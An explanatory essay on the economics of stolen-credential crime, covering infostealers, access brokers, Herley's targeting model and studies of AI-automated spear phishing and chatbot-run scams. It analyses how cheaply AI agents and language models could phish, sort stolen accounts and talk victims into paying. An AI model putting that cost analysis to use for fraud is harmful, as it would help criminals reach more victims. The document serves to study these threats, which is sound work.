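# How AI agents change the economics of crime with stolen credentials

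## What is credential-based crime, and who earns money from it?

Credential-based crime starts with a stolen credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system. This is most often a password, but it can also be the data that keeps a person logged in or the key that one program presents to another. Criminals steal credentials in bulk, trade them on online markets and use them to empty accounts or break into company networks. Software has done much of this work since long before language models existed. The rest has taken human time, which has limited how many stolen logins were worth pursuing. AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to results with little human direction. They can take over some of the work that people still do. Whether this increases crime depends on whether that work was what limited it.

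### Credentials and how criminals get them

Thieves rely on people reusing passwords, but stolen passwords are losing value because many services now also ask for a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone. A stolen session token gets a thief past that obstacle. The token is a small piece of data that a service stores in the browser when someone logs in, so that the person need not log in again on every page. Anyone who copies it can enter the account without going through the login checks, and can stay for as long as the token is valid. Access keys are credentials for programs. A company's software presents a key to a cloud provider or an AI service, which does the computing and bills the company, so a thief with the key can use or resell computing power at the company's expense.

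Phishing means tricking people into handing over their credentials. The FBI's public warning *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes criminals who pose as bank staff by text, phone or email, or copy a bank's website, to collect both the password and the one-time code meant to protect the account.

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and other data from an infected computer. The data taken from one computer is called a stealer log, which criminals usually sell as a unit. Victims commonly install such malware themselves, along with pirated applications, game cheats or fake copies of popular software, according to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), which analyzes one infostealer and a program that delivers it.

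Credential stuffing requires no contact with the victim. Criminals take username and password pairs that leaked from one service and try them on others, hoping that people reused them. Any of these methods can end in account takeover, the unauthorised control of someone else's account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from account takeover at $359.7 million in 2025.

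### One login, from theft to cash-out

If an office worker installs a pirated game on a home computer and gets an infostealer with it, several people can make money from the infection. *Beyond The Gates* (Avgetidis, Alrawi and colleagues, 2023), which followed more than 4,500 users of such malware through 2019 and 2020, distinguishes three roles. The developer writes the code and sells licences, the service provider rents the malware out, and the operator runs it against victims and needs little skill. One person can hold all three roles. Rent was as low as $12 a week in that study, and runs from $50 to over $1,000 a month according to Sophos' *The growing threat from infostealers*. The 2023 study estimated profit margins of 81% to 98% for service providers, although the sums were modest, with the best earner clearing at least about $11,000 a month.

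Some operators now share their proceeds instead of paying rent for malware. Boyton and Sancho's *From Stealers to Systems* describes programmes that charge nothing upfront and let the people who spread the malware keep 70% to 80% of the proceeds. One programme had more than 150 users and gathered over 30,000 logs in six months, or roughly 200 per user.

The office worker's log can be on sale within hours. Microsoft reports that such logs often cost $10 to $50. A likely buyer is an access broker, who buys logs in bulk, tests which logins still work and resells those at a markup. If this log holds a bank login and a session token for the employer's network, the two can go to different customers, and the same data can be sold more than once. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) lists brokers, fraudsters and ransomware affiliates among the buyers that infostealers supply. A ransomware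 affiliate breaks into a company, locks or copies its files and demands payment, using someone else's tools and brand name. At Qilin, one of the largest such brands, affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom. Microsoft reports that some break-ins happen within two or three days of the theft and others months later.

The bank login leads more directly to money. Its buyer still has to cash out, which means turning access to the account into money they can keep. The FBI describes thieves who quickly wire the balance to accounts that criminals control, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets. Some thieves use a money mule, a person who receives stolen money in their bank account and passes it on, usually for a cut.

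The people who discuss getting into bank accounts and the people who discuss laundering money seem to be largely different. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network, and sorted them into six stages from technical tools to money laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage, but that figure overstates specialisation because most accounts posted a couple of times and disappeared within a day. Stronger evidence is that only 259 people posted in both the bank-fraud and the laundering community, when about 890 would be expected by chance given how many communities each person visited. Forum posts are still an imperfect guide to who does each job.

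### The arithmetic of a simple fraud

Figures from a betting-site fraud help explain why criminals divide the work and why they ignore so many of the accounts they could enter. According to a criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice (2024), a group used leaked credentials in a November 2022 credential-stuffing attack that opened about 60,000 customer accounts at a site SecurityWeek identifies as DraftKings. The department reported that the thieves added their own payment method to about 1,600 of these accounts and withdrew the balances, about $600,000 in total. They sold access to the others. One attacker had his own online shop for stolen accounts, CyberScoop reported, and a reseller bought accounts in bulk and offered them through his own marketplace.

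Averaged over every account the group entered, $600,000 comes to $10 each: a 2.7% chance of taking $375. Now suppose, with invented figures from here on, that a lone thief needs ten minutes per account to find out whether it holds money and to withdraw any that is there. The leaked list and the software cost $5,000. That is a fixed cost, the same whether the thief attacks one account or all 60,000. The ten minutes are the marginal cost, the cost of attacking one more target. Nobody pays the thief a wage, so the right price for those minutes is their opportunity cost, meaning what the thief could have earned by spending them on the best alternative. Expected profit is then the average result over many attempts:

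expected profit per account = (chance of success × money taken) − marginal cost

If the thief could otherwise earn $12 an hour, ten minutes cost $2 and each account has an expected profit of $8. Working through all of them would bring in $480,000, less the $5,000 fixed cost, but it would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If the thief could instead work through, for example, a list of accounts already known to hold money, an hour might be worth $90. Ten minutes would then cost $15, and the same account would have an expected loss of $5. The fixed cost doesn't affect that decision, because the thief has already paid it.

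Most of a thief's expense comes from false positives, which are accounts that take effort to attack and yield nothing. At these odds, the thief opens 37 or 38 accounts for each viable target, meaning one that would yield money if attacked. If the thief's time is worth $12 an hour, finding a viable target costs $75, well below the $375 it yields. At $90 an hour the search costs over $560, and the thief does better by selling each login unopened for a dollar. The DraftKings group drained a few accounts and sold the rest, which is consistent with this arithmetic, but the site may also have stopped the withdrawals.

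### What software already did, and what an agent adds

The ten minutes in that example overstate the case for agents. A thief with 60,000 accounts at a single site can have someone write a script, a fixed list of instructions for a computer, that logs in to each account and reads the balance. The script is paid for once, so its cost per account is almost nothing. Credential-based crime already used a good deal of this kind of automation before agents.

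| Job | Who or what did it before AI agents |
|---|---|
| Copying credentials from an infected computer | Malware |
| Trying leaked passwords on other services | Scripts |
| Checking whether a login works | Scripts |
| Searching logs for a named bank or company | Market search pages and filters |
| Composing lures and talking to victims | People, often with templates |
| Judging what an unfamiliar account is worth | People |
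| Acting inside an account | People, or a script for one particular site |
| Managing mules, laundering and customers | People |

The theft itself took very little time or labour. Many infostealers finish collecting and sending their data within a minute, according to Sophos. Avgetidis and colleagues describe automated checking of credentials as a standard phase of the trade, but Boyton and Sancho list validation among the jobs that labour has constrained, along with running malware distribution, processing logs and deciding what to sell where. Boyton and Sancho write for Trend Micro, a security company that sells defences against these crimes, and their own report mentions validation scripts. The two accounts are compatible if validation covers more than one job. A script can establish that a password works, but it has usually taken a person to work out whether the mailbox behind it belongs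 to a student or to a company's head of payments.

The later jobs look harder to simplify. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) identifies the tedious work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, not least because police and service providers keep making that work harder. On Dread, posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the work.

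An agent differs from a script in how it chooses the next step. Hughes and colleagues explain that, for programming tools, developers train a model to produce commands, such as an instruction to read or write a file. Ordinary software carries out each command, and the cycle repeats. If a betting site moves a button, a script written for that site stops working until someone rewrites it, whereas an agent can work out how to use an unfamiliar page from its contents. An agent can also use the meaning of text to distinguish a mortgage statement from a mortgage advertisement, while a keyword filter would return both. When a step fails, an agent can try another approach instead of stopping.

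These abilities matter most where a script would cost more to write than it would earn. The office worker's log might hold logins for dozens of sites, with one account at each. No one would write dozens of scripts for that, and a person might need an afternoon to go through them. An agent can do this varied work at a low marginal cost. Agents may also change who does the work. Garg and Dev, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue that criminals specialised because better defences had made attacks costlier and more complex, and that each extra supplier adds a point where a scheme can fail. If a model can supply the missing expertise, a group has reason to bring outside jobs back in-house. Their position paper has no data, but ordinary firms use the same logic when deciding what to outsource.

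Hilt and McArdle, also of Trend Micro, go further. They expect agents to adapt to each victim and to make schemes profitable that once took too much labour, but they say most criminal groups are still experimenting with rudimentary AI. Europol similarly reported in 2026 that fraud networks were already using generative AI for scripts and for voice bots that screen victims before a human takes over, but that agents that plan and act by themselves were still "a developing driver for crime".

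### Using AI and gaining from it

Evidence that criminals use AI does not by itself show that AI has increased crime. Uplift is the difference between what criminals achieve with AI and what the same criminals would have achieved without it. The FBI labeled 22,364 of the roughly one million complaints it received in 2025 "AI related". That count does not measure uplift, because it would be the same whether AI had made all of those crimes possible or the criminals would have committed them anyway with old templates.

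Hughes and colleagues found that criminals used AI a good deal, but saw little sign that it made them more capable. Programmers in the criminal underground used it mainly in place of copying code from elsewhere, checking for errors and looking up commands, and most of those who benefited were already skilled. Beginners got little from it because ready-made scripts served them better.

The two measures can differ widely, as the betting fraud shows. If an agent had emptied the same 1,600 accounts that people emptied in 2022, AI would have been involved in every theft, but the uplift would have been zero unless the thieves used the time they saved to steal from other victims. If the agent had also found money in the accounts that the group sold unopened, that extra money would count as uplift, minus whatever the buyers would have stolen anyway.

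## How do criminals decide which targets are worth pursuing?

The betting-site fraud calculation treated every account as an equally good prospect, but criminals usually have some information about which targets are more promising. A bank login is a better prospect than a pizza chain login, and a stranger who answers an odd email is a better prospect than one who deletes it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012) worked out how a criminal should use such hints and when the search stops being worthwhile. He used the mathematics that radar engineers and doctors use to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

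### Herley's model of targeting

Suppose a criminal could attack any of N people. A share d of them are viable targets, and each of those yields a gain of G after the cost of the attack. Attacking anyone else wastes an amount C. The criminal cannot see who is viable, but can rank people by how promising they look and attack everyone above a cut-off. If t is the share of viable people above the cut-off and f is the share of non-viable people above it, then

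profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

The first term is the money from viable targets and the second is the effort wasted on false positives.

If a criminal attacks everyone, t and f both equal 1, and the attacks are profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). In the betting fraud, this is true when an attempt costs less than $10, so the thief could profit from attacking the whole list at $2 an account but not at $15.

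A criminal who does choose faces a trade-off, because a looser cut-off lets in more viable targets but also more false positives. Herley draws this as a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a graph of t against f. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the criminal attacks nobody, to the top right, where the criminal attacks everybody. Picking people at random gives a straight diagonal between the two corners. A useful ranking gives a curve above the diagonal, which is steep at first because the best prospects come first, and flattens as the prospects get worse.

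The criminal should stop where profit peaks. Treating t as a function of f, and setting the derivative of profit with respect to f to zero, gives

d·G·(dt/df) = (1 − d)·C

and therefore

dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

Here dt/df is the slope of the curve (the d's are calculus notation, not the share of viable people). At that point the criminal adds about one viable target for every G/C false positives, so the gain from that target barely covers the losses from the failed attacks. The criminal doesn't attack anyone further down the list, even someone who would certainly have paid.

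The right-hand side rises when attempts cost more relative to the gain or when viable targets are rarer. A higher slope means a point further left on the curve, where the criminal attacks fewer people, both viable and non-viable. In Herley's example, the criminal's ranking puts a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and the gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is viable, the best strategy reaches 81.8% of viable targets. If one in a hundred is viable, it reaches 34% of a group a tenth the size, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold. Where viable targets are very rare, a tenfold drop in their share can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

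It is hard for criminals to rank targets more accurately, as Herley (2016) illustrates in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram, after decades of medical research, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Criminals have much less to learn from, because they need many past victims to discover which traits victims share, and they need to know those traits to find many victims.

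Stolen credentials make this problem easier, because the thief can look inside an account before deciding what to do with it. If a script can read the balance, the ranking is close to perfect and takes almost no effort, but checking the mixed logins in a stealer log takes work. An agent could help by making failed attempts cheaper, which lowers C and moves the thief along the curve, or by reading accounts well enough to improve the ranking, which gives the thief a better curve.

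### Why an implausible story can pay

The title of Herley's 2012 paper refers to a fraud in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. In an online collection of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. By then the story was widely ridiculed. The fraudsters had already invented the fortune and the corrupt officials, so they could easily have named a different country.

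In Herley's explanation, sending the email costs almost nothing per person, but once someone replies, a human has to spend days or weeks corresponding with them. A person who becomes suspicious at the last step takes up nearly as much of that time as one who pays. In the model's terms, the correspondence is the "attack", and the wording of the first email serves as the ranking. An absurd story drives away people who would have asked a sensible friend or looked it up, and the few who answer anyway are more likely to pay.

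Herley writes that a more believable email would probably bring in more replies and more victims but less profit. This argument holds only while replying to people is expensive.

### What happens when attempts become cheaper

The following numbers are invented to show what a fall in C does. A thief can reach one million people, of whom one in 1,000 is viable, and each viable target yields $2,000. Assume that t = √f, so that a cut-off which lets in 1% of non-viable people lets in 10% of viable ones. The slope of this curve is 1/(2√f). Setting that equal to Herley's expression gives

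t = √f = (d/(1 − d)) × (G/2C)

for as long as the answer is no greater than 1. If a failed attempt costs $20, t comes to about 0.05 and f to about 0.0025. The thief attacks about 50 of the 1,000 viable targets and about 2,500 other people. The victims bring in $100,000, the failures cost $50,000, and $50,000 is left as profit.

If the cost of an attack falls to $2, the thief reaches about 500 victims and makes about $500,000, ten times as much as before, but also makes about 250,000 fruitless attempts, 100 times as many. (Strictly, G should also rise by $18, since it is net of the cost of attack, but that changes little.) At $1, the formula gives t = 1, so the most profitable choice is to attack everyone, which makes about $1 million. Attacking everyone at $2 would also be profitable, but it would make only about $2,000, far less than the $500,000 from attacking selectively.

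In this example, the thief's profits rise even as the success rate falls from about 2% of attempts to 0.2%. Attempts grow nearly 100-fold while the number of victims grows tenfold, so counting only attempts would greatly overstate the growth in victims. A security company could also truthfully report a sharp drop in the success rate in the same year that its customers lost more money.

How much the thief gains depends heavily on the curve. The square-root curve describes someone who is bad at choosing and ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one only two times in three. Herley also plotted curves for rankings that get such pairs right 90% and 99% of the time, assuming that scores for both groups follow bell curves. The same thief would get the following results on those curves.

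| Cost of a failed attempt | Ranking right 67% of the time (t = √f) | Ranking right 90% of the time | Ranking right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50 victims, $50,000 profit | 358 victims, $421,000 profit | 828 victims, $1.47 million profit |
| $2 | 500 victims, $500,000 profit | 818 victims, $1.27 million profit | 950 victims, $1.80 million profit |
| $1 | 1,000 victims, $1.0 million profit | 901 victims, $1.50 million profit | 968 victims, $1.86 million profit |

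A tenfold fall in cost multiplies profit by ten for the thief who is worst at choosing targets, by three for the middle one and by about 1.2 for the best, who was already reaching most of the viable targets. Attacking everyone is also no longer the best strategy at $1 an attempt. A thief with the 90% ranking still earns the most by leaving about 70% of non-viable people alone. Cheaper attempts never reduce the number of victims in this model, but the tenfold gain came from the assumed curve, and Herley chose his own curves for convenience, without measuring them on any real crime.

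If attempts still cost $20 each, moving from the 67% ranking to the 90% ranking in the table raises profit more than eightfold. For a human thief who chooses targets poorly, an agent that only sorted accounts could be worth nearly as much as one that made every attempt ten times cheaper.

Cheaper attempts also make a criminal less likely to run out of money. Herley points out that a criminal who stands to gain 1,000 times the cost of an attempt should be willing to fail about 1,000 times for each success, but that few could afford the long runs of failure. With $10,000 to spend and attempts at $20 each, a criminal with a one-in-1,000 chance of success has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a single victim. Herley therefore expects real criminals to be more cautious than his formula implies they should be. At $2 an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 5,000 tries, and the chance of finding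 no victim drops below 1%. The criminal would also learn something from each failure about who is not worth attacking, at a tenth of the cost.

People with unusual weaknesses may lose the most protection. Herley compares one large group of viable targets with the same number of people split into 20 groups, each needing a different kind of attack. On his 90% curve, the criminal's best strategy reaches 34% of viable people in the single group but only about 2% when they are split up. The split makes viable targets 20 times rarer within each attack, which raises the slope about 20-fold. If a failed attempt cost one-twentieth as much, the slope would come back down and the split would no longer protect people, provided that the agent could switch between the 20 kinds of attack without someone paying to set up each one.

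### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) examines what happens when criminals who work on each victim individually compete with criminals who don't. He calls an attack scalable if its cost less than doubles when the number of targets doubles, as with spam. A targeted attack takes work for each person, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. For both kinds of attack, revenue is the number of people attacked times the share who fall for it times the average amount taken from each victim.

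A mass attack can reach far more people than a targeted one on the same budget. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800, and a targeted attacker with that budget, spending an hour at the US minimum wage on each person, would reach 386 people. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one tailored to them. That is 4.5 times the success rate, which is too little to offset a mailing list nearly a million times as long. Herley calculated that personalising the emails would pay for the spammer only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one.

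Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, remark that this conclusion about personalisation may no longer hold now that AI can do the tailoring. Whether it holds depends on how much a criminal can take from each victim. An AI-written message that cost a hundredth of a cent would still be five times too expensive for the spam campaign, but it would be a trivial expense for a fraud that takes $2,000 from each victim.

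By Herley's definition, an agent that works through accounts one at a time is still making a targeted attack, because each extra account needs more computing. But if an agent cut the cost per person from $7.25 to seven cents, the $2,800 would reach about 40,000 people instead of 386. That is still a tiny fraction of the spammer's audience, so the attacker would still have to pick people with more to lose than average, though they would no longer have to be rich. Herley's condition for picking targets this way is that the money must be concentrated among a few people and the attacker must be able to tell who they are.

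Cisco, which sells network security, estimated that annual revenue from mass spam fell from $1.1 billion to $300 million between June 2010 and June 2011, while revenue from targeted attacks rose from $50 million to $200 million, according to eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals* (2011). Dark Reading's *Targeted Attacks 10 Times More Profitable Than Mass Campaigns* (2011) adds Cisco's estimate that a targeted attack cost five times as much as a mass attack and yielded ten times the profit. Herley would expect a high profit on each targeted attack from criminals who had found valuable victims. Cisco's totals seem to contradict Herley, but they are harder to believe, because the most detailed study of spam that Herley later cited put all spammers' combined revenue at tens of millions of dollars a year.

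The 2010 paper explains why most people never attract a criminal's personal attention, but not why so many careless people also escape mass attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) addresses that question. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley argue that a criminal who attacks many people at once has to make a profit across the whole group. If an attack would lose money because it fails against most people, the careless ones escape too, because criminals can't identify them in advance.

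Their example is a person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these gives one open account per million people attacked. Anyone else who tries the same trick gets into the same account, so if 100 criminals try it, each can expect a hundredth of the balance.

Florêncio and Herley's analysis of reused passwords is the part of their work most relevant to agents. Suppose a criminal has 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords, 1% of the owners use the same password at their bank, and software can work out the bank and username for 1% of the owners. The criminal then has a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account. They counted only what a script could find because they considered it plainly impractical for a person to search 1,000 accounts for clues to the username.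 If an agent did the reading and identified the bank and username for half of the owners (an invented figure), the same passwords would open five bank accounts.

Even then, the criminal might not keep any money. Florêncio and Herley multiply all of the criminal's income by the chance that the bank fails to stop the fraud. If the bank blocks 90% of fraudulent transfers, it removes 90% of the income, regardless of how the criminal got the password or how little the search cost.

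### Would chatbots end the need for gullible victims?

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied Herley's argument to language models in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They argued that fraudsters already had plenty of replies but were short of the labour needed to talk each person into paying. This is especially true of pig butchering, an investment fraud in which someone spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust. If a chatbot held those conversations, one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of frauds at once, in any language. They thought this was a larger risk than better phishing emails, which many people were then testing chatbots on.

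Fraudsters would therefore no longer need an opening that drives most people away. In Herley's terms, C falls, the best point moves to the right along the curve, and a subtle story that attracts many doubtful people becomes worth telling. Many more people might believe a patient and flexible stranger than believe in the Nigerian fortune. Schneier and Raghavan also expected criminals to combine chatbots with personal data sold by brokers, which would also improve the ranking.

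More recently, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar made the same point about people who had felt safe because they were too clever for the Nigerian fraud. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a podcast episode hosted by McKenzie, he said that many people had made this assumption and that it would fail as sophisticated frauds became cheaper. His example is a fake company that takes programmers through several job interviews and asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement through a login page that steals their email password. None of this requires AI, as Goregaokar says, but it has been too expensive to do to ordinary people. At least five people in one programming community encountered a version of this fraud within days of his publishing the idea, but five cases can't show whether the attackers used AI or how many other people they approached.

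Schneier and Raghavan were making a forecast and gave no figures for cost or success. Their conclusion is also stronger than the model supports. Selection does end on the square-root curve once attempts are cheap enough, but on Herley's own curves some selection is profitable as long as a failure costs anything. A chatbot that takes over the conversation may not eliminate the cost of failure, because a false positive can still bring in the police or get a mule's bank account closed. Herley's later paper, drawing on his work with Florêncio, identifies mule recruitment as the limiting factor in password theft. If that is right, stealing from more victims would still depend on the same limited supply of mules.

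Chatbots that can talk to victims also weaken one of the defences Herley proposed. He suggested flooding criminals with false positives, such as fake bank accounts and people who answer scam emails with no intention of paying, since even a modest fall in the share of viable targets could ruin a fraud that depends on rare victims. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023) describes a test of this idea in which a chatbot played the victim. It drew many times more replies from scammers than had been reported for earlier automated systems, although the simpler system used for comparison also did better than expected. Writing those replies takes up a human fraudster's time, but a fraudster who also uses a chatbot loses only a little computing on each one.

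### Does the model describe real criminals?

Some evidence supports its central assumption, that false positives waste time criminals could use elsewhere. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study that used a language model to keep scammers talking, recorded fraudsters putting the word "alaye" in their first few messages. According to the study, Nigerian scammers use the word to recognise one another and avoid wasting time trying to defraud a colleague, which they would have no need to do if they had time to spare.

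The explanation of the Nigerian emails is less well supported. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* identifies the main gap, which is that Herley counted the emails people send but had no data on which ones succeed. The absurd email may be what the essay calls "the weapon of the weak scammer", sent in great numbers by beginners who earn almost nothing, while a few skilled fraudsters make most of the money with better stories.

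The essay's other, simpler explanation is that the fraud may have begun with Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied it. They may have kept Nigeria in the story because some victims travel to check, and it is easier to produce a convincing official or government office at home than in Romania. The essay suggests testing this by finding out where the senders are, since senders outside Nigeria who pretend to be Nigerian would support Herley's explanation. This is difficult in practice, and *The gift of the gab* (2019), a study of 44 email conversations with people advertising fake rental homes, could draw no conclusion about origin because most of the emails had passed through a service that hides the sender. Only six of the scammers gave a telephone number, and four of those numbers were of a British type that can be answered anywhere in the world and that West African fraudsters often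 use to look British.

Deborah Schaffer, a linguist who has studied these emails, told Dark Reading for its article *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?* that she found Herley's theory persuasive up to a point, but that many scammers probably write clumsy English because they haven't mastered the language. Herley's theory doesn't require the clumsiness to be deliberate. He thought criminals were more likely to find the best strategy by trial and error than by analysis, and copying whatever has worked would have the same effect. But trial and error requires feedback, and a beginner who finds one victim in a year has little chance of learning which wording was responsible.

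Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who had collected these emails for years with his mother, an anthropologist, says in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post named after Herley's paper, that victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors and bankers, whose past success made them overconfident. He also calls Herley's argument circular, because it amounts to saying that the bait catches whichever fish will bite. The first objection weakens Herley's description of victims as the "most gullible" more than it weakens his formula, which requires only that people who answer a strange email be more likely than others to pay, a condition overconfident professors would meet. The charge of circularity goes too far, because Herley made a prediction that could prove false: a more believable email would find more victims but earn less.

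AI makes it harder, in one way, to test Herley's claim that scam emails are unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If the emails become fluent, it could be because AI has made the conversations less work and scammers no longer need the filter, or because scammers who always wrote badly now have help. Fraudsters who use AI to write the first email but still answer replies by hand provide a better test, because they can easily fix their English but lose as much time as before on each person who replies but never pays. Herley was probably right if these fraudsters still offer strangers a share of a Nigerian fortune, even in flawless English. If they switch to believable stories instead, the old emails were probably the best that scammers could write.

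## How much does an attempt cost with and without an AI agent?

In Herley's model, the number of people worth attacking depends on the cost of a failed attempt. The examples above used invented prices, but real ones exist for spear phishing, in which the attacker researches each person and writes them a tailored email. Although spear phishing is only one way to get credentials, researchers have timed people and language models doing the same job and counted how many recipients clicked.

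### An experiment with 101 people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of email. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly sorted them into four groups of about 25. One group got an ordinary spam email and another got an email written by human experts. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote an email based on what it found and sent it without human help. The fourth group got emails from the same tool after a person had checked them and corrected some.

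| Email | Share who clicked | Human time charged per email | Other costs per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | $0.01 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | $0.01 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $0.05 |
| AI with a human check | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $0.05 |

The other costs are one cent for the web domain that sends the email and, in the AI groups, four cents for using the models. To see how much work the tool saved, the researchers did the same tasks by hand for four people. This took about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing.

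The matching 54% rates are weak evidence that AI does as well as an expert. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be from 35% to 73%. A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69–79% clicked on emails written by hand with an expert method. The experts in the 2024 study also did less work than the table implies, because they wrote one email, an invitation to join research projects, and sent it to their whole group.

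### From clicks to profit

Heiding and colleagues turn these results into money with a short formula:

expected profit per email = (p × q × m) − (w × t + C)

Here p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to money (the conversion rate), and m is the amount taken. The hourly wage the criminal gives up is w, the hours spent are t, and the other costs are C, which is not the same as Herley's C. The paper prints the cost as wt − C, but its results follow only if the cost is wt + C. Dividing the profit per email by t gives the profit per hour.

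The researchers set m at $136. For q they used 2.35%, with 0.6% and 7.9% as low and high alternatives. An AI email then earns 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or about $1.72. At the average US wage of $34.55, one minute of human time costs 58 cents, and the other costs bring the total to about 63 cents. The profit is $1.09 per email, or roughly $66 an hour at one email a minute. The paper's full results, in profit per hour, are these:

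| Conversion rate and wage | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI alone | AI with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, US wage | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| 2.35%, US wage | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| 7.9%, US wage | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| 0.6%, Russian wage ($5.47) | −$5.1 | −$4.6 | $17.9 | $4.5 |
| 2.35%, Russian wage | −$4.0 | −$2.0 | $94.8 | $36.5 |
| 7.9%, Russian wage | −$0.6 | $6.1 | $338.6 | $137.9 |

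A negative figure means the criminal would earn more in an ordinary job. By this measure, spear phishing is almost never profitable for human experts but nearly always profitable when AI does it alone. The researchers estimate that AI increases profit by up to 50 times, but this ratio means little when the human's profit is near zero or negative.

The experts' column includes 30 minutes for every recipient, although the experts sent everyone the same email. Spread over 25 people, those 30 minutes come to 72 seconds each. At the middle conversion rate and US wages, the experts would then have earned about $52 an hour, not far below the figure for the AI. Heiding and colleagues reasonably reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group. The AI's advantage is therefore in reaching people who have too little in common to be sent the same email.

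In the other column, for AI with a human check, each email takes 4 minutes 24 seconds. The checker's time costs $2.53 at US wages, but the email earns $1.79, so a few minutes of supervision can use up the entire profit. Someone working through the whole list would lose about $11 an hour, whereas the table shows a gain of $7.40. This is probably because the researchers averaged the hourly profit of individual emails, which gives the quick ones too much weight.

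The researchers estimate that building the tool took 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage of $62 an hour. At Russian wages, a phisher would recover that sum after emailing 2,859 people at the high conversion rate, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the low one. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), replaces the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25. This lowers the three figures only slightly, to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860, because the criminal's time was already a small part of the cost.

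These group sizes are probably too high, since they combine an American engineer's wage with a Russian phisher's. If the phisher built the tool at the Russian wage, it would cost about $1,400 and pay for itself after about 900 emails at the middle conversion rate. A developer could also rent one tool to many customers, as infostealer developers do.

### What a click is worth

Everything in the profit table depends on q and m, which the experiment didn't measure. The values for q are conversion rates from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35%, with 7.9% for food and drink companies and 0.6% for real estate companies. The value for m, $136, is an industry estimate. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that credible conversion rates for phishing are lacking, and that they probably overestimate profits because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

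Multiplied together, the middle conversion rate and the payoff make each click worth $3.20. A more cautious approach is to ask how low the conversion rate could fall before the criminal stops making a profit. Keeping the $136 and the measured click rates gives these break-even points:

| Value of the criminal's time | Human experts, 30 minutes per email | AI alone, 1 minute per email |
|---|---|---|
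| $34.55 an hour | 23% | 0.86% |
| $5.47 an hour | 3.7% | 0.19% |
| $2.25 an hour | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0.07% |

If labour is free, an AI email costs only five cents, so fewer than one click in a thousand needs to make money for the attacker to break even. The human expert does better than the AI in the same row, because the expert's only cost is then the domain. In this model, the AI's only advantage is the time it saves, so that advantage shrinks as wages fall.

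For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured conversion in real criminal campaigns by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changing the links in some of its emails to lead to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Over 26 days, 347.6 million emails advertising medicines brought in 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. Only 0.27% of visitors tried to buy anything, about a ninth of the median rate in legitimate marketing, and each visit was worth 26 cents on average. Herley uses this campaign in his comparison of mass and targeted attacks.

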